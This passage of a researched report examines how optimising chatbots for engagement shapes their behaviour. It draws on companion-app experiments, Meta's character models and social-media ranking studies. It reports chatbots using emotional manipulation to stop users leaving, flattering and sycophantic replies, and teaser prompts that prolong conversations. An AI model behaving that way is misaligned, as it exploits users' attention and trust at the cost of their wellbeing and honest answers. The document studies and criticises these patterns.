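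With ordinary chatbots, return visits give developers a reason to build something people find hard to leave. Blind votes give them much less reason, because the voter doesn't know which model she is talking to and may not get it again, so a developer gains little from making her attached to it. Votes on single answers can still reward a pleasing first impression.

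## What companion apps select for

On a companion app, the conversation is the product. Replika gives each user one companion. Character.ai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Chai let users choose from a huge number of characters, such as friends, mentors and figures from fiction.

Companion apps are the clearest case of many fine-tuned models competing for users' time. A character is mostly a written description that the model receives before the chat begins, so a developer can switch the model behind a character overnight. A bored user can open another character in seconds. Developers judge a model mainly by whether users stay and come back.

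### Chai's early experiments

William Beauchamp, who founded Chai, recalls in Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU* that he first wrote bots for news and recipes, which nobody used. Then his sister built a therapist bot. The next day the app had 20 active users, who spent an average of 20 minutes on it. He concluded that people wanted judgement-free conversation more than information. But he also says the models of the time were very weak, and a weak model's faults are easier to notice in a recipe than in a conversation.

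Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how Chai then began choosing replies by their effect on users. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, which they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. The method had four steps:

1. They collected 50 million partial conversations from the app and recorded what the user did after each reply.
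2. They trained reward models to predict that behaviour. One predicted whether the user would carry on chatting, one whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for a new one, and one whether both would happen.
3. For every message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.
4. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

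| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A developer that looked only at conversation length would have picked the version with the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 12% and 25% is probably real, but the difference between 25% and 30% could be chance. Someone who asks for a new reply has rejected the old one, so the models with higher retention were partly selecting replies that satisfied people. This gives some support to the view that return visits are a better sign of quality than time spent.

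The paper's abstract links a rise of up to 70% in conversation length to a rise of more than 30% in retention, but the version with 30% better retention lengthened conversations by only 17%. These changes are relative, so a 30% rise could mean that 13 users in 100 stayed instead of 10. The paper is also a company's own account, and some of its figures are missing, with an "X" left as a placeholder.

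### From retention to screen time

Chai next tried mixing models. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the app pick one of three small models at random to write each reply. Users of this blend spent more time on the app than users of OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and more of them were still using it after 20 days. Lu and colleagues credit the variety of the replies, and general ability evidently wasn't the main reason these users stayed.

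One of the three models, Vicuna, kept fewer users at first than the other two but then lost them more slowly, so a short test would have underrated it. Chai's tests have become very short. Outside developers can submit fine-tuned models, and had submitted 1,211 by January 2024. Beauchamp told Latent Space that Chai puts each new model in front of 5,000 users and evaluates 20 to 50 models a day. Getting feedback used to take 30 days and now takes about three hours, which is too short to measure how many users stay for a month.

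The company's stated goal has changed too. In a blog post about the 2023 experiments, Chai Research said its main measure was the share of new users who send a message on day 30. In its January 2024 white paper, the main measure was engagement, calculated from screen time (Chai Research, 2024). According to a timeline on its website, the company's training research in November 2025 aimed to increase revenue and screen time, and new models raised both by 25% the next month. Total screen time includes return visits, so a model can't raise it just by dragging out each chat. But every extra minute counts as a success, including those the user regrets.

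*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the same kind of selection in more detail. It covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each of the last eight on the public for a week, measuring how regularly people used the characters and how much active users used them. Seven of the eight improved on the version before, with gains of up to 8.8% in regularity and 19.4% in amount of use.

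Version 12 was the exception. Meta's reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 71% of the time on users' conversations, well above the usual 50–65%, but people used it about as regularly as before and 2.9% less heavily. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on a reward model that was reliable only up to a point, and they now aim to keep that win rate below 65%.

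During the same project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Users who write a character presumably want it to stay in character, so selection for engagement can coincide with a real improvement. But Nie and colleagues assessed the models on engagement, safety and how well they followed the character's description, not on whether users were better off.

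### Replies to "goodbye"

How a companion app responds when a user tries to leave is a good test of whose interests it serves. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to prolong the chat.

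The share of manipulative replies was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. A public benefit corporation runs it for users' wellbeing.

Probably less than a third of all conversations end in manipulation, because many users leave without saying goodbye. In three other datasets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye. If users of the five apps behave similarly, manipulative farewells would appear in roughly 4–9% of conversations, though more often in long ones.

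The audit also can't show where the behaviour came from. Chai had trained a model to make chats end less often, yet had the lowest share of the five. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else. Some replies may be melodrama from models that learned to write fiction.

To measure the effect on use, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. They were then free to leave. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

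| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
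| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the others. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In 250 conversations that continued, 75% of people repeated that they were leaving. One person answered the pleading reply with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

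Continued use and the wish to quit can therefore rise together. Someone who stays another minute to argue with a clingy chatbot adds to the day's engagement but also has a new reason to delete the app. If she normally uses it for ten minutes a day and stays 47 seconds longer because the chatbot writes that it is grabbing her arm, her usage rises by about 8%. The developer still loses usage time overall if she then visits more than about 7% less often, but a test that ended the same evening would measure only the extra 47 seconds.

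A longer test would probably eliminate replies that grab or plead, but it might well keep the ones that hint at one more thing. Those hints had the largest effect on use and no measurable effect on the wish to quit, although people rated them as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Selection for retention may therefore favour manipulation that doesn't bother people enough to make them leave. The evidence on quitting is weaker than the evidence on use, because people were imagining an app they had never used, and one clingy reply in an experiment may annoy them less than the same reply every night.

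### Liking it less, wanting it more

People could come to resent a clingy companion over several weeks, or they could grow attached to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that made it seek a relationship with the user by joking, claiming feelings and taking a personal interest in them. They made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1), by adding or subtracting the pattern at different strengths.

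They distinguished liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the urge to continue it. The two usually go together, but people can want something without liking it, as in addiction. The table compares people given the warmer versions with people given the colder ones.

| | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Liking | How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
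| Wanting | Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Wanting | Intention to seek AI company in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Wellbeing | Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Wellbeing | Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, could be chance |

The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Meanwhile, people grew sadder at the end of conversations, and this sadness increased faster with the warmer versions. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this happens to one extra person for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also talk about personal matters.

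The evidence on how much people wanted the chatbot has gaps. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so the rise may partly be a reaction to the experiment ending. When participants could spend extra time saying goodbye, 44% did, but those with warm versions were no more likely to do so than those with cold ones. Nobody measured whether people would have kept coming back without being paid.

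Still, the result suggests that running longer tests may not be enough to protect users. A month-long test would correct for the warm version's early appeal, but it could still favour that version if people keep wanting its company after their enjoyment fades. People liked and wanted the chatbot most at a strength of 0.5, and full strength put them off, so selection for engagement seems likely to favour moderate warmth over constant declarations of love.

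### The case for companionship

Defenders of these apps argue that companionship is a service like any other. Beauchamp points out that a chatbot replies at three in the morning, when friends are asleep, and doesn't judge. People don't expect a novel or a video game to improve their mental health, and adults may reasonably spend an evening with a fictional character because they enjoy it. On this view, engagement roughly measures helpfulness, because users came for a pleasant conversation.

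The best evidence of benefit comes from some of the same researchers who exposed the manipulative goodbyes. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, an earlier paper by De Freitas, Stefano Puntoni and colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one part of the research, people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

Kirk and colleagues' results don't refute this. They recruited a cross-section of the public, so a benefit to very lonely people could disappear in the average. Their main comparison was between warm and cold chatbots, and a cold chatbot may be some company too. People who had discussed personal matters with a chatbot for a month were no better off than 1,506 people who had talked to one only once, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to these two groups at random. Warm chatbots improved people's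 mood slightly more than cold ones right after a chat, though this effect faded over the month. Perhaps a companion relieves loneliness for an evening without making a person less lonely in general. That would still be valuable to the user, unless it took the place of seeing friends. The three-week study of personal advice found that people's satisfaction with their social lives was only slightly lower.

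This defence covers offering company, but not every way of prolonging it. A developer can provide emotional support without pressing users to stay, as Flourish does. And a user who says she needs to go to bed has told the developer that she wants to end the conversation.

### How far this applies to general assistants

A third of Kirk's participants had used AI for company in the past year. Of those, 68% had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a dedicated companion app. General models are also becoming more relationship-seeking, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale in a test of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a strength of about 0.3, not far below the 0.5 that people found most appealing. The results on attachment therefore probably apply to general assistants too when people use them for company.

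These findings apply much less to practical work. Kirk's participants rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, in the first week or the last. A developer would therefore have had a reason to make its model warmer if it asked users how engaging the model was, but not if it asked how helpful it was. Three small models could beat GPT-3.5 at keeping people on Chai, but this doesn't suggest that they would be better at fixing a spreadsheet.

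When users say goodbye, the manipulative reply that works best may also carry over most easily to assistants, because it doesn't depend on attachment. De Freitas and colleagues tried the "one more thing" reply on another 1,160 people, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. An assistant can produce the same curiosity by ending an answer with an offer to reveal a common mistake, which a helpful answer would have included if it mattered.

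## What recommender systems and app stores show

Most of the chatbot tests described so far lasted a month or less. Social networks have tracked their users for much longer, and some of their experiments ran for years. These networks rely on recommender systems, programs that choose which posts or videos each person sees. App stores offer a different comparison because their customers choose between whole products, as chatbot users do.

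### Ranking by predicted engagement

When someone opens Facebook, there are far more new posts than she could read. The recommender system estimates how likely she is to click on, like or comment on each one, then combines the estimates into a score:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of her feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It reports that most large platforms rank mainly this way, though real systems often have hundreds of extra terms.

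Ranking posts by predicted engagement brings people back more often. Several platforms have kept some users on a feed that mostly shows the newest posts first. Those users spent less time on the platform and returned less often, even after months or years. In 2020, three months on such a feed cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

These results are some evidence that people get something they want from engagement ranking, since they returned by choice. But the ordinary feeds in these comparisons also used measures of quality, which may partly explain why people returned.

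### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family over passively watching videos. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on internal documents, reports a second motive, which was that comments, likes and shares had fallen throughout 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually leave.

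Facebook measured its success in points, with one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a share without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Such a choice can change which posts people see. Suppose a feed ranks posts by their expected points. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment, while a post insulting a political party has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a significant comment. The feed would rank the insulting post higher, with 1.25 expected points to the photo's 0.5, even though the photo is four times as likely to be liked.

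| Points for a significant comment | Expected points, holiday photo | Expected points, political insult |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

A comment congratulating a friend and one objecting to an insult both get 30 points. The numbers are invented, but real recommender systems have this problem.

Facebook's tests in August 2018 found that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments had slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. But many of the users surveyed by the company's data scientists that summer felt that their feeds had got worse. As with the flattering version of GPT-4o, the change looked like a success when measured by return visits.

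Cunningham and colleagues cite another Facebook test from the same year, in which the change raised the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. So it's unclear from the surveys whether the average user was better or worse off.

Facebook's researchers were more certain about the effect on public debate. They found that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier and more sensational because such posts earned comments and shares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One successful BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, got 16,000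 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it.

An A/B test before launch would probably have missed much of this, because publishers had little reason to change what they wrote until most of their readers had the new feed. CNN Business reports that Facebook put together the first version of the ranking in just over a month, although a spokeswoman said the company had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested various versions.

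Staff later proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of shares. Early tests showed that this reduced false content about health and civic matters, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an employee's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the company's measure of interactions. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any such system and that a team was working to limit the damage.

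This is good evidence that a company can know about a harm and still put engagement first. It's weaker evidence that competition forces companies to do so, because the memo doesn't show that Facebook would have lost users to a rival.

### What Twitter's users wanted to see

Facebook's documents don't show whether people wanted the angry posts. Perhaps the feed was showing them posts from angry accounts they had chosen to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

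The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every post, including whether they wanted to see more like it. The table gives the average difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one.

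| What the researchers measured | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Authors' hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political side | +0.08 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers wanted to see such posts, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Readers wanted to see such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

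People slightly preferred the posts in the engagement feed overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. The engagement feed's political posts were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking, even though it showed them political posts they liked less.

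Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten posts they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

A developer that tries to reduce flattery by asking users what they want, instead of watching what they do, could run into the same problem, because people may sincerely ask for replies that take their side. The researchers had more success when they used people's stated wishes but broke ties in favour of less hostile posts. This greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more posts from their own side.

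The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to work with, half of them chosen for engagement. A company could search a far larger pool and might find political posts that people of both parties would welcome.

### Gains that take months to appear

A short test may show the profit from annoying users before they have had time to react. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how their team at Google measured this slower reaction. They wanted to know whether people who saw poor search advertisements gradually learned to ignore search advertisements altogether.

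Even in a longer A/B test, seasonal changes and changes to Google could hide the small effect of learning. So the team added a final period in which both groups saw the same ads. If one group still clicked less, the likely reason was what its members had seen earlier.

To track the learning as it happened, the team also showed the new version to a fresh random sample of users each day and compared them with people who had been seeing it all along. Both groups saw the same advertisements, so a difference in clicks reflected the second group's longer experience with the new version. People's clicking habits changed quickly at first, then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve.

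Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 20% on the first day, but people's willingness to click eventually falls by 30%. If t is the number of days since the change, revenue as a multiple of its old level might follow this curve:

revenue = 1.2 × (1 − 0.3 × (1 − e^(−t/60)))

| Time since the change | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| First day | +20% |
| 14 days | +13% |
| 30 days | +6% |
| 90 days | −8% |
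| Long run | −16% |

A two-week test would favour the extra advertisements, even though they would reduce daily revenue from about day 49.

Based on real results, Google halved the number of ads in mobile search over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that both users and the business benefited, though they don't say by how much. They attribute changes in people's habits to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to.

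Cunningham and colleagues collected similar cases from social media and video.

| What the company did | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube began to reward watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and grown after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from a group of users' feeds | Users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month | Users were less active after two years |

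Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Tests that short would have given YouTube a reason to keep promoting tabloid videos and Facebook a reason to drop its quality measures. Chai's tests of companion models last only three hours.

These cases are the best evidence in this comparison that the market rewards quality, at least for companies willing to wait. But they come from a few successful platforms, and companies have little reason to publicise cases where better quality lost them users. A longer test can also favour products that users become attached to without enjoying, a pattern Kirk and colleagues found in some chatbot users.

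### Asking people what was worth their time

Platforms can also ask users about individual posts. YouTube asks a small share of viewers what they thought of a video, then trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. It uses those predictions when it ranks videos. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys like this.

The predictions can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The wording matters too. People give most things four or five out of five, so YouTube tried to get more informative answers by offering mostly superlatives as options, up to "absolutely outstanding". A chatbot developer that asks whether a reply was helpful could easily find that nearly everyone says yes.

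Even so, surveys can help. In a 15-day test, Facebook ranked political content partly by predicting whether users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

### The Los Angeles verdict

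In a March 2026 case about platform design, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

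The judge refused the companies a new trial in June. AP (2026) reported that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and YouTube did the same less than a week later. Neither company had yet filed its full arguments. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". During the trial, YouTube argued that it isn't a social media platform.

American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the woman's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. A chatbot developer might find it harder to use the same protection, because its own model writes the replies.

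One jury's decision about one person doesn't measure the average harm from feeds. Experiments that changed how platforms rank posts have usually moved broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. But a small average effect can include a large effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% could be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot, which encouraged harmful behaviour only in susceptible users, would produce this pattern.

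The verdict could also change what companies find profitable. Meta can easily afford its share of $6 million, but there are thousands of similar lawsuits, and a thousand $6 million awards would total $6 billion. A feature that slightly increases use for most people but badly harms a few would then look much less attractive, even if it passed every A/B test.

### Rank raises downloads, and downloads raise rank

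App stores publish charts of their most popular apps, which let customers see what other people chose. *Paying Incumbents and Customers to Enter an Industry* (Bresnahan, Li and Yin, 2016) reports that Apple ranked the top 500 free and paid apps in its store every day. Apple kept the formula secret, but developers believed that daily downloads counted most. More downloads raised an app's rank, which helped more people find it.

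Carare (2012), in *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand*, compared the ranks of Apple's top 100 apps with demand for them the next day. Customers were willing to pay about $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app without a rank. The effect fell steeply after the first few places but remained economically significant for apps in the top 50.

A feedback loop like this can create a winner by chance. Suppose two equally good apps start with one download each, and each new customer picks an app with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. In the long run, the leader's share is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, so half the time one app ends up with more than three-quarters of the downloads. If 1,000 customers chose without seeing the counts, each app would almost always get between 45% and 55%.

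Real customers also care about quality, and nobody can rerun an app store's history to see what else might have happened. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running several versions of the same market at once. They let 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

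Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

Hits were bigger in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, because the songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

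In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts showed people false download counts that made the least popular songs look like the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall. A misleading chart can therefore leave customers with fewer products they like.

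### Bought downloads and fake reviews

Developers have a reason to fake popularity if it can lead to real popularity. Bresnahan and colleagues studied a broker that paid people in tokens, exchangeable for gift cards, to download apps. Most never seriously used the apps. Developers bought the downloads just to get their apps onto a chart where real customers would see them.

Spending $100 improved an app's rank by an estimated 2.2% the next day, or about five places for an app ranked 227th, the average among listed apps in the data. The typical developer lost money at first, because an ordinary download was worth only about 70% of what it cost to buy one.

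Buying downloads helped good apps as well as bad ones. The estimated effect halved once the researchers compared each app with itself over time, which suggests that the better apps had bought more downloads. A good new app can also go unnoticed without promotion. But the chart still misled customers, who couldn't know that some of the downloads came from people collecting gift cards.

App stores try to limit manipulation of their ratings and rankings. *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (2020) notes that Apple banned paid installs, while Google discouraged them and allowed them only if developers weren't using them to manipulate the store's measures. Apple (2026) reports that in 2025 it blocked nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews, about 15% of all the ratings and reviews it processed, and kept about 11,500 apps off its charts. These figures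 show how often people try to cheat, but they don't measure the success rate.

Stores for customised chatbots, such as OpenAI's GPT Store, could develop the same loop if they put the most-used chatbots first. The loop could be even stronger for companion characters, because a user can open a popular one in seconds without installing anything. A store can weaken the loop by showing people new chatbots, as Chai does when it tests each new model on its users.

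### Choosing posts and writing replies

A feed can only show posts that somebody has written. Facebook's ranking changed public debate partly because publishers and political parties learned what it rewarded, which took time. A chatbot developer doesn't have to wait for others to adapt, because it can train its model directly on users' reactions. Cursor's five-hour loop shows how quickly this can happen, so a chatbot could develop harmful behavior much faster than Facebook's publishers did.

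The developer also has more power to fix problems. Facebook couldn't make BuzzFeed write better articles, but OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update for everyone within days. The finding that engagement ranking spreads political anger therefore doesn't apply directly to chatbots. The broader finding that a company can mistake a reaction for approval still applies to chatbot developers.

A chatbot's replies are harder for outsiders to judge than social media posts. When a misleading post goes viral, some of the people who see it will object. Facebook found that comments that engaged politically mixed audiences tended to be of much higher quality than those that engaged only one side. A private reply provides no such signal because only one person reads it. A developer would have to create one, for example by asking the model about the same quarrel from each person's point of view and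 checking whether it sides with both.

### When users can learn from experience

Google's users learned to avoid bad ads because they could click on one and see that the page was useless. Programmers can probably learn to distrust a bad coding assistant in the same way, and a test lasting several months should detect that.

Users may never find out that a chatbot's personal advice misled them. In the revenue formula, that would be like setting the 30% fall in clicks to zero. The gain would then last forever, and a longer test would only make the developer more confident in it. So the lesson from Google carries over much better to work that users can check than to advice they can't.

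The comparison with YouTube's tabloid videos has the same limit. Viewers can often recognise trash after watching it, even if they couldn't resist clicking. But a calm, well-written reply from an AI model that wrongly takes the user's side doesn't look like trash, and the user may be grateful for it.

### Paying users and fear of losing them

Facebook and Twitter offered their feeds for free and made most of their money from advertising. Many chatbot users pay, and long conversations can cost a subscription business money. Evidence about time spent on feeds is therefore a weaker guide to what chatbot developers will want.

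With Facebook's 2018 change, Zuckerberg was willing to let time spent fall. The company worried that people were interacting less and might leave, and any subscription business has the same worry.

### Habits, memory and switching

People often stay on a social network because their friends are there, but a chatbot user can leave without persuading friends to leave too. This should make chatbot companies more sensitive to bad quality than Facebook was.

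Stored memory has the opposite effect. Suppose a rival chatbot would save someone ten minutes a week, but she would need five hours to teach it what her current one knows about her work. She would have to use the rival for 30 weeks to recover that time. If she expects her current chatbot to catch up before then, she will sensibly stay with the worse one, and its developer would count her as a satisfied customer.

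Slow reactions also make it hard to learn from the users who do leave. In Facebook's experiment, removing quality measures raised activity at first, and the company saw a decline only when it checked again two years later. If chatbot users took as long to react, the developer would have replaced the model several times before they left, and would struggle to tell which version drove them away. It could solve this by keeping a small group of users on an older version, as social networks do, but those users would miss improvements.

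Letting people choose their own settings may not help much either. An internal Meta document found that only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn that option on, but 35% left it on when Meta turned it on for them. ChatGPT's users can ask for a blunter personality, but if they behave like Meta's users, most will keep OpenAI's default, and that default will matter far more than the range of choices.

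### Popularity among chatbots

Chatbot apps compete in the same app stores as other apps, so early success can bring more users regardless of quality. The music experiment suggests that this effect won't save a bad chatbot or ruin an excellent one, but it could easily determine which of several good ones dominates. This is another reason to treat market share as weak evidence of quality.

LM Arena's blind votes remove the influence of fame, much as hiding download counts did in the music experiment. Salganik and colleagues could reasonably treat independent listeners' choices as a measure of a song's quality, but it doesn't make sense to judge a chatbot's advice that way.

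Chatbots also differ from songs in that popularity can change the product. A popular chatbot gives its developer millions of new conversations and ratings to learn from. An early lead won by luck could turn into a real advantage in quality if the developer trains on whether code runs, but training on thumbs-up ratings for personal advice could instead use that lead to make the model better at pleasing people.

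## What this implies for how models behave

A developer that keeps whichever version writes working code will end up with a different model from one that keeps whichever version gets the most thumbs-up ratings. The table shows how seven behaviours should change under four kinds of selection. Single votes include thumbs-up ratings, hearts and choices between two answers. Checked results are outcomes someone can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. "Observed" means that an experiment or a real product has shown the effect. "Predicted" means that the effect follows from the incentives but has no direct evidence.

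| Behaviour | Single votes | Return visits | Renewed subscriptions | Checked results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | More (observed) | More (observed) | More on personal matters (predicted) | Less when the user is wrong (predicted) |
| Praise | More (observed) | More, up to a point (observed) | Slightly more (predicted) | No change (predicted) |
| Length | Longer (observed) | No clear change (predicted) | No clear change (predicted) | Longer if graders count points covered (observed) |
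| Prompts to continue | No clear change (predicted) | More (predicted) | Fewer if they annoy people (predicted) | Fewer (predicted) |
| Admitting uncertainty | Less (predicted) | Less (predicted) | More where users discover mistakes (predicted) | More if wrong answers lose points (predicted) |
| Disagreement | Less on personal matters (observed) | Less (predicted) | More where users discover mistakes (predicted) | More when the user is wrong (predicted) |
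| Ending the conversation when the task is done | More (observed) | No clear change (predicted) | More (predicted) | More (predicted) |

The evidence on return visits is the weakest, because it comes from OpenAI employees' accounts of one version of GPT-4o. As the last row shows, Meta's chatbot ended more conversations after training on hearts, which may look surprising. It sometimes said goodbye too early, so the training didn't teach it to recognise when a task was done.

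Competition's effect on the length of answers depends on who is judging. LM Arena's voters favoured longer answers, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a May 2026 update that gave ChatGPT fewer overly long replies. Checked results can also reward padding. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, gives points for each criterion met, so a longer answer has more chances to score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) corrects for this on the clinicians' version by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

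ChatGPT has already prompted users to continue conversations. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the farewells that kept people chatting on companion apps. OpenAI doesn't explain where the teasers came from, so they are only weak evidence that selection for engagement produces this behavior.

Users also reward speed. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on questions in two of its settings because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. Users can notice a ten-second wait more easily than a mistake that another ten seconds of reasoning might have caught.

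The scoring rule determines whether checked results encourage a model to admit uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so the model should answer only when p > c/(1 + c). If wrong answers lose no points, any chance of being right makes guessing better than saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

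### Warmer models made more mistakes

Many people want a friendly chatbot even if they don't want a flattering one. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests what happens when a developer trains for friendliness alone. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

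The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. They sometimes added a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling or suggested a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
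| The question and a wrong answer the user believed | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

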